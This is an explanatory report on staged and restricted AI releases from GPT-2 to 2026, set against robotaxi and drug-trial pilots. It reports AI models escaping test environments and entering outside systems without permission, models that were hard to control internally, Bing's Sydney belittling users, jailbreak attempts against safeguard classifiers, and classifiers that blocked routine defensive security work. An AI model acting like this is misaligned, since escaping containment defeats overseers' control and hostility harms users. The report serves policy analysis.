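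3. Hosted: people use it through a website or app, and it stays on the developer's servers.
4. Through an API: other companies' software can send it requests, but it still runs on servers the developer controls.
5. Downloadable: users get the weights.
6. Fully open: users also get the training data and other components.

As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off a customer, limit how much anyone uses the model or add safeguards. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. A robotaxi regulator that approves an expansion too early can still suspend the service, as California's DMV did with Cruise. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have saved, so any review that could block their release has to happen before the download.

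Restricting who can download a model is also unreliable. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 12 days left little time to study them.

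In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks copies were circulating on public file-sharing networks. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak may have made that decision easier, though Meta also had business reasons to want developers using its models.

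Solaiman still considers restricted downloads worthwhile because they make sharing harder. But a company that restricts downloads may not be able to wait for the results of its trial.

### The trial in India

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, tested a Bing search chatbot called Sydney in India in 2022. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). When a user asked how to give feedback, Sydney reportedly replied that it didn't learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

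The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies. Microsoft began a wider preview in February 2023, and journalists soon saw similar behaviour. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), the company said that the Indian tests had used earlier models and helped inform the new Bing.

The trial had already revealed the main weakness. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the complaints from November described the chatbot going wrong after long conversations. Microsoft capped conversations at five turns only after the February launch, but it could have started with that cap and raised it as the model improved. Microsoft may have believed its adjustments had worked, but it could easily have checked. Unlike a robotaxi company, which can't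 put its cars through thousands of real emergencies, a chatbot company can run thousands of long conversations before launch without exposing the public to any of them.

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a safety board that the company ran jointly with OpenAI. The board's processes dated from 2021, and models that reached certain capability thresholds had to go through its review before their first release. But Microsoft ran the Indian test without the board's approval and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft had earlier denied that the test used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and confirmed it only after the investigation came out.

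OpenAI's directors couldn't easily tell what the safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one of them.

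OpenAI also warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the strange and inaccurate replies might take time. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, according to Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft still launched within three months of the complaint, even though its trial had produced bad results, its partner had urged delay and it had a body meant to review new models.

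### The preview that stayed small

Voice Engine can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and released the safer uses first. In September 2023 the system began providing ChatGPT's voices, and in November developers got six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. Late that year a few trusted partners began privately testing the riskier ability to copy other people's voices.

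OpenAI had planned to offer that feature to as many as 100 developers. By March 2024 it had decided to stop at about ten, after hearing from policymakers, educators, industry experts and creative workers, according to The Japan Times (2024). It was an election year, and voters in New Hampshire had recently received robocalls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) left open "whether and how" the company would release its synthetic voice feature widely. It also said that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. These conditions were much clearer than any OpenAI had set for GPT-2.

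The partners' results don't seem to have caused the cutback. The examples OpenAI published were all encouraging, including one in which doctors used a school-project video to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. The main worry was that strangers would use the tool for fraud or political deception, and a pilot with ten trusted partners who had agreed not to impersonate anyone couldn't show how likely that was. The people OpenAI consulted probably influenced the decision more than the pilot did.

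OpenAI still restricts voice copying. According to The Decoder, newer models appeared to have replaced Voice Engine by March 2025. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers". OpenAI's current guide has the same limit. Approved customers must upload a recording of the speaker reading a consent phrase, and each organisation can copy at most 20 voices. This largely meets the first of the 2024 conditions, though the guide doesn't mention a list of protected voices. Any API customer can now design a new voice from a written description, as long as they don't ask for an imitation of a real person.

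OpenAI has therefore kept this ability from the general public for more than two and a half years, but other companies offer it. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups were already selling voice-copying technology when OpenAI decided to withhold its own. OpenAI's rival xAI now lets users create up to 30 custom voices for free.

### How the cases compare

OpenAI used waiting lists for several of its other early systems. It opened GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to selected developers through an API in June 2020, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that better safeguards had made this possible. Its image generator DALL·E 2 followed a similar path in 2022, and in 2024 it delayed a new voice mode for ChatGPT:

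| Release | Limited access | General access | Stated condition | What was learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | No serious misuse or worrying finding | Convincing text, hard to detect | Nothing visible in the plan |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Better filters | Early users flagged biased images | More varied images of people |
| Bing chat | By November 2022 | May 2023 | Review by a joint safety board | Long chats could turn hostile | Five-turn cap, after the February launch |
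| Voice Engine | Late 2023 | None | Speaker's consent, list of protected voices | Useful to patients and teachers; outsiders feared misuse | Preview cut from 100 developers to about ten |
| ChatGPT voice mode | July 2024 | Autumn 2024, for subscribers | Ability to refuse certain content | More work needed on refusals | Delay of at least a month |

The voice mode is a modest example of a release gate that worked. OpenAI demonstrated it in May 2024 and planned to start the rollout in late June, but postponed the rollout so that the system could better "detect and refuse certain content", according to VentureBeat.

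OpenAI's staff and leaders also agreed on a fallback for GPT-4o, the model behind the voice mode, because there was little time for safety tests before its launch that May. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that staff had already checked, Sun Journal reported. This was sensible because it made a bad result easier to act on. It also meant that the tests would determine which version OpenAI launched, but probably not whether it launched one.

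These cases may make refusals look rarer than they were. Companies usually announce a preview when they hope to release the product, and a model that a company tested privately and then dropped would rarely leave a public record. Solaiman lists some systems that developers announced but kept closed, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher. Those were refusals of a kind, but they did not follow a public trial.

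### Learning in public, and the competition

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It argues that small releases help the company improve its safeguards, and that people need to see what the technology can do to prepare for it. OpenAI showed Voice Engine to policymakers from the summer of 2023 and used the preview to urge banks to stop verifying customers by voice. That advice was useful whether or not OpenAI ever released the feature, because criminals could get voice copying from other companies. The Decoder described a similar view when Bing's chatbot ran into trouble, that large AI models can do the most good only if companies develop them together with society.

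DALL·E 2 supports the argument, since early users' complaints led to changes before general release. Bing supports it less well, because although public users exposed the chatbot's problems within two weeks, a user in India had already reported them in November. The argument is much stronger for hosted models than for downloadable ones, because a company can't use what it learns to fix copies it no longer controls.

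The main objection is that competitors set the timetable, regardless of what a company learns. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan because it wanted to give others a test case of a full staged release, so its rivals don't seem to have hurried it. But they weakened the case for stopping, since withholding GPT-2 would have protected few people once larger models were available.

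Competition probably mattered more for Bing, given how worried Microsoft's staff were about ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI held back Voice Engine while start-ups were selling voice copying. OpenAI may have had less to lose, because voice copying was a side product, whereas Microsoft saw the chatbot as a rare chance to win users from Google.

Restraint can also spread between competitors. After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, the AI company Hugging Face and a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. In August 2019, AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that versions of GPT-2 and a similar model of that size were already public. OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 more than twice that size the same month.

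## What did the restricted AI releases of 2026 decide?

The restricted AI releases of 2026 delayed wider access by weeks or months and led to stronger safeguards, but none of the developers ended up withholding models that capable from the public. The US government took part in the decisions, unlike in earlier years. In June it forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw a model already on sale, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. By the autumn Anthropic was releasing each new model to the public and to vetted specialists at the same time, with different safeguards for each group.

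### Mythos Preview and its condition

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it rated above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It later added about 150 more organisations.

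Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer models of that strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it would try those safeguards first on a weaker model. The safeguard requirement was a clearer condition than OpenAI had set for GPT-2, because it depended on Anthropic building something specific. But Anthropic gave no figure for how well the safeguards had to work, so it would decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

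The preview could do little to test the condition, because the partners were looking for flaws to fix and needed the same abilities that the safeguards would block for the public. Project Glasswing was mainly a head start for defenders. Its most relevant result would be how many flaws they repaired before similar models spread. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the project within 90 days, by 6 July, but it released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 27 days before that deadline.

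The case for releasing it early depended almost entirely on the safeguards working, since they were supposed to stop the public version from helping anyone attack software that hadn't been repaired yet.

### The evidence for releasing Fable 5

The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 comes with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The existing partners received Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

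Anthropic reported several tests of whether people could defeat the classifiers with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Outside researchers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug-hunting programme. A partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

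By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would put the rate of discovery below about one in 330 hours of similar effort. If 10,000 people each spent an hour trying after the launch, they could still find up to 30. This estimate is crude, because one hour of testing differs from another much more than one mile of driving does, and most of the public is less skilled than the testers. But attackers need only one jailbreak, and they can share it.

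The British result was the best reason to wait, since a few more weeks might have shown whether the testers could finish what they had started. Anthropic argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so the aim should be to make them slow and difficult enough that the company can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for new attacks.

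Anthropic made up for some of the uncertainty by blocking too much. It wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Customers who asked about biology or chemistry mostly got an answer from the weaker model. This limited what the public received, much as a city might admit robotaxis but keep them off freeways, but it let Anthropic launch sooner than if it had waited for more precise classifiers.

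### Three days on the market

The Commerce Department applied export controls to both models three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

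| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced | More than 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched | Anyone (Fable); vetted partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | Export controls imposed | No customers |
| 26 June | Government approved a partial return | Over 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos only) |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned, a day after the controls ended | Anyone (Fable); vetted partners (Mythos) |

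Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after opening it to everyone. It could withdraw the model immediately because it had never released the weights.

According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that people would soon bypass the safeguards on the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why the public shouldn't have a Mythos model without safeguards, so officials had some reason to react strongly when the safeguards seemed to fail in the first week.

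Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic also explained that its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. If the classifiers block 100 dangerous kinds of request and 300 harmless ones, for example, someone who gets one of the 300 through has bypassed the safeguards but gained nothing dangerous. The company classed the Amazon finding as this kind of bypass.

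Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its evidence is good. CyberScoop noted that the abilities in the Amazon report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge, and other researchers can repeat the comparison with the older models. But the comparison can't show how long the rest of Fable 5's safeguards would have held. Officials had seen only three days of public use when they acted, and leaving an unsafe model available could have been much worse than a few weeks without it.

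Before the models returned, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

Here a specific finding did change the product. The drawback is that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, and security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it's also hard to see why the government needed a new classifier before it would lift the controls. The government may have wanted reassurance more than a particular level of safety.

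Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting one that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker still has to do
- how easily other people could obtain the technique

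The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first point, based on Anthropic's evidence. The two sides might have avoided the shutdown if they had agreed on such a scale before June. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so the government would need to check them.

Anthropic's own process had approved the release of Fable 5, and only an outside authority reversed it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

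### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the export controls, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

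*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 government-approved organisations, whose names OpenAI didn't disclose. OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would help test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Twenty vetted organisations can provide good evidence about normal work but, like Voice Engine's trusted partners, little about misuse. Most of the evidence on misuse had to come from testing, including work by human experts, which continued during the preview, and more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks.

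OpenAI did have its own criterion, the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which marks the most serious category in its policy on dangerous capabilities. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold. OpenAI reached this conclusion before the preview began, so the result could support starting the preview but couldn't show whether the partners' experience was good enough to end it.

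The government's criterion for starting the preview seems to have been whether the model resembled Mythos, and it published no criterion for ending the preview. CAISI tested the model further, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had permission to go ahead (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

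OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. This is some evidence that the extra stage altered the product, but it's hard to tell how much because the article doesn't specify the changes. They might have closed a dangerous gap that CAISI had found or stopped the safeguards from interrupting ordinary work.

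The testing doesn't seem to have affected the release date much. Before the preview, Altman had told employees he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came after 13 days. Perhaps the testers found nothing serious enough to need more time, or perhaps everyone was working to Altman's timetable.

OpenAI had also been trying out the model for much longer than 13 days. On the day of the general release, one software executive wrote that he had been testing it for months, and another described losing access. OpenAI's private trial may therefore have produced more useful findings than the preview the government requested. The preview probably helped mainly by giving officials time to do their own tests.

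OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government had taken a rival's best models off the market. It had already been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before that, so it might have agreed anyway. Still, this is better evidence of deterrence than most approval systems provide, because OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request and said openly that it didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

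### An entry test without an exit test

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. But the review process it called for wasn't ready when the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly this sequence:

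1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part in the process, and the order prohibits using it as a mandatory licence. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

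The order creates a pre-release stage and a test for which models should enter it, but it doesn't set a result that a model must achieve to leave that stage. It also doesn't set a minimum length for trusted partners' early access. If officials found a serious problem on the thirtieth day, the order would give them no power to delay the launch. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

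Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August, but the public couldn't read it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a process they hadn't seen. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, AI policy advocates urged the president to publish the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that reason doesn't justify hiding what happens to a model that fails.

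Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics also worried Washington might be deciding who got a head start. That head start gives the early users of a restricted preview a different incentive from robotaxi passengers, who usually want the service to grow. A bank that gets a powerful model before its competitors may be content for the preview to last, because general release ends its advantage. Most of the pressure to expand comes from the developer and the customers it has left out.

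The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is even less of a barrier to release. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The auditor assesses whether the controls work, but a company can release a model without waiting for the auditor's approval.

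Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord could still matter indirectly, because directors would find it harder to approve a launch after a bad audit than with no audit at all.

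The accord also addresses incidents during testing, which previews can't prevent because they only limit which customers can use a model. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

### From a preview to permanent tiers

After the summer, Anthropic stopped giving specialists models of this class months before the public. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic released the next pair together on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

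The partner list has also become a permanent system. In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three tiers of access and moved the existing Glasswing partners into one of them. Security teams can apply for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate programme for life scientists.

OpenAI had similarly already offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. It seems to have kept its security model separate in the next generation, since Anthropic's comparison with rival models lists both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

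Google's Gemini 4 is harder to classify. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May that let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI may therefore have tested Gemini 4 before its release, but the agreement doesn't establish that it did, or that a bad result would have delayed the launch.

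A preview lets a company decide when everybody can have a model, while permanent tiers let it decide which abilities each customer can have, and the public may never get the most dangerous ones. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, and the public already has it. Mythos 5.2 is therefore not a pilot for Fable 5.2 in the usual sense, because nobody has to decide later whether to extend it to the public.

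Vetting users makes sense for hacking and biology, where the danger depends heavily on who is using the model. A hospital's security team and a criminal might send the same request about the same flaw. Vetting can give the team access and keep the criminal out indefinitely, whereas a preview only delays when both can use the model. Vetting also lets defenders keep the abilities they need without making the public wait for perfect safeguards.

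Tiers offer much less protection against faults that don't depend on who the user is. If a new model misleads people about the work it has done, or its public classifiers have a serious gap, ordinary customers can encounter it on the first day. Anthropic still tests its models before release, and it gave some customers early access to Fable 5. But a few weeks of wider use by a limited group could reveal problems that those tests missed.

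The models behind the classifiers are also improving quickly. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 90 per cent. Anyone who completely defeated the public safeguards would therefore get a more capable attack tool with each version. A good summer record for Fable 5's safeguards is useful but incomplete evidence about Fable 5.2, like a robotaxi's safety record from before a major software update.

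### Money and restraint

Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

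Both reasons may have played a part. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since a company growing this fast is usually close to some important financial event. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, and it blocked more requests than many customers would have liked. But it launched before British testers had finished looking for a universal jailbreak. A company without competitors or a share offering to think about would have found it easier to wait.

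The share offering also gave Anthropic a reason to cooperate with the government. Bove observed that investors might be wary of a company whose products officials could turn off at will. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Commercial pressure therefore encouraged both a quick release and more outside testing.

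In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This weakened one possible constraint. The best argument for dropping the commitments is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a promise made in advance is most useful when it has become hard to keep. Anthropic can still choose to pause, though outsiders now have less to hold it to if a test goes badly just before a launch.

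OpenAI has at least removed one deadline by delaying its own share offering. Altman said in September that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still had to show that its business was growing. On the day of Altman's announcement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

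The strongest sign of restraint came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Those models were far stronger than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training.

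If either company permanently withheld a model because of those tests, it would be a clearer refusal than anything in the public record of staged releases since 2019. But so far the report shows only what employees believe and that some models remain unreleased, which could also be because they aren't finished. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but neither committed to withholding a particular model.

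Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would help protect the public by keeping the models away from criminals. It would do much less about a model the company can't control, because the company might still run thousands of copies to write code and do research. The companies' testing incidents have already shown that a model can reach outside systems even when it has no customers. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

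## What rules would make a pilot's results binding?

About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) give that figure as the usual industry benchmark in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, although they think earlier estimates relied on narrow or biased methods. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, reports that success rates held steady in 2025. Robotaxi regulators and AI companies have rejected far fewer than nine in ten pilots, so drug trials are a good place to look for rules that make results binding.

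Drug companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks its safety in a small group, Phase II tests whether it works in patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm that in many more patients. The move from Phase II to Phase III has the lowest success rate, according to *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, a review of older figures, because Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works. Suppose 50 per cent of drugs pass Phase I, 30 per cent of those pass Phase II, 60 per cent of the rest pass Phase III, and regulators approve 90 per cent of what remains. Out of 100 drugs, 50 would pass Phase I, 15 would pass Phase II, nine would pass Phase III and about eight would reach the market.

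Companies drop some drugs for reasons other than bad results. They had commercial reasons for ending as many as a third of the trials that stopped in Phases I and II between 2005 and 2010. A company that drops a drug because the market looks too small isn't basing that decision on the trial's results.

Still, four rules make it hard for a drug company to explain away a bad trial. It has to name the main outcome, or *endpoint*, before the trial starts, so it can't switch to a more flattering one later. A control group shows how patients would have done without the drug. The company has the burden of proof, so an unclear result usually counts against it. And it generally can't sell the drug until regulators approve it, so there are few paying customers or sales staff to defend a drug that fails.

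### What doesn't carry over to software

A robotaxi's software can change during a pilot, whereas a Phase III drug trial tests the same molecule that pharmacies later sell. If a company updates its software every week, a one-year pilot covers 52 versions, and the city then has to decide whether to expand a 53rd. Officials could ban updates during the pilot, as China does during the tests for its national pilot, but a year-long ban would keep cars with known faults on the road.

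A control group is also harder to arrange. A city could choose at random which districts get robotaxis first, but the cars would drive between districts, and serious crashes are too rare for a comparison of a few districts to reveal much about safety.

A more practical approach is to treat some updates differently from others. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), British officials decide for each pilot which hardware and software changes a company must report before making them. A city could let earlier results stand after a small change and require new tests after a large one. But someone would have to judge which changes are large, and even a small change can have large effects.

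The FDA, the American drug regulator, piloted a faster route for medical software with nine companies. The scheme, which law professor Colleen Chien describes in The Regulatory Review's *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn*, combined precertification with monitoring of the products. This suits software that changes often, but it is less strict than drug trials because more of the evidence arrives when people are already using the product.

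### A stopping rule

The idea that carries over best is to set the criterion before the pilot begins. Suppose a city wants to stop a robotaxi pilot if the cars crash much more often than human drivers. It plans a pilot of about 5.3 million miles, the distance over which human drivers would average 10 reported crashes at the national rate. It must then choose how many crashes are too many, given that cars exactly as safe as human drivers could have seven or 13 by chance.

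The usual tool for this is the Poisson formula, which applies when events are rare and independent. If the city expects *m* crashes, the probability of exactly *k* is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!. Suppose the city stops the pilot at 16 or more crashes. Adding up the probabilities from 16 upwards, the rule would wrongly stop an equally safe system (*m* = 10) about 5 per cent of the time, and would stop a system twice as dangerous (*m* = 20) about 84 per cent of the time.

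The city can stop the pilot as soon as the 16th crash happens without changing these odds, because a crash count can only go up. A system five times as dangerous as human drivers would typically reach 16 crashes after about a third of the planned distance.

The rule gets much weaker as the pilot shrinks. Fifty cars that drive 2.5 million miles a year would need about two years to cover the full distance. The table shows what happens if the city stops counting after a year, or counts only injuries, with the expected numbers rounded:

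| What the city counts | Expected at the human rate | Stop at | Chance of stopping an equally safe system | Chance of stopping one twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes over two years | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| Reported crashes over one year | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| Reported injuries over one year | 2 | 5 | 5% | 37% |

The city could make the one-year rule stricter by stopping at eight crashes. This would catch the dangerous system 78 per cent of the time, but it would also stop 13 per cent of equally safe systems.

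A company shouldn't be allowed to expand its fleet just because it avoided the stopping rule, since one in six of the systems that are twice as dangerous would also avoid it. The city could set a second threshold and let the fleet grow only if there are 12 crashes or fewer over the two years. With 13 to 15 crashes, the fleet would stay at its current size while the company collected more evidence. Only 4 per cent of the systems that are twice as dangerous would then expand, but 21 per cent of equally safe systems would have to wait or stop.

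A fixed crash count also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a broken leg, and the company could keep the count down by avoiding difficult streets. The city would need to settle the routes, the definition of a crash and the human benchmark in advance, and set separate rules for problems such as blocked ambulances. Officials might also change the threshold after a bad result, and Wallsten doubts that such commitments hold. Writing the threshold into the permit wouldn't prevent this, but officials would have to do so in public.

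### Who counts, how many cars, and how fast

A stopping rule also depends on an honest count of problems, and Cruise showed that an incomplete report can badly mislead a regulator. Random checks are one remedy. Chien notes that the US Patent and Trademark Office audited randomly chosen trademarks and found inaccuracies in its register. Transport officials could likewise choose 200 robotaxi trips at random and compare the recordings with the company's reports. If the company had left out a problem on one trip in 50, the sample would contain about four such trips. These checks would take staff time and require officials to watch footage of passengers and passers-by.

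A cap on the fleet stops a company from expanding without a new decision. In August 2026 Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, allowed the ride-hailing company Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, to run up to 15 supervised cars for one year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The cap protects Londoners but also limits what they can learn. If each car drives 50,000 miles in the year, human drivers would have only one or two reported crashes over the fleet's total distance, so the crash record couldn't justify much expansion.

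Caps therefore need to rise in steps small enough to reverse. A city that doubles its fleet every three months from 50 cars would pass 1,000 after 15 months. If something went wrong, it could go back one step by removing half the cars, and most regular passengers would still have some service. After a single jump from 50 to 1,000, going back would mean removing 95 per cent of the cars, which officials would find much harder to defend. The drawback of smaller steps is 15 months of slower growth and five decisions instead of one. Beijing accepted a similar trade-off when it changed mostly one condition at a time.

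### Britain's pilots

Britain is trying two more of these rules, automatic expiry and a named authority that can refuse. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 won't be fully in force until late 2027, but since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in self-driving cars, with or without a safety driver.

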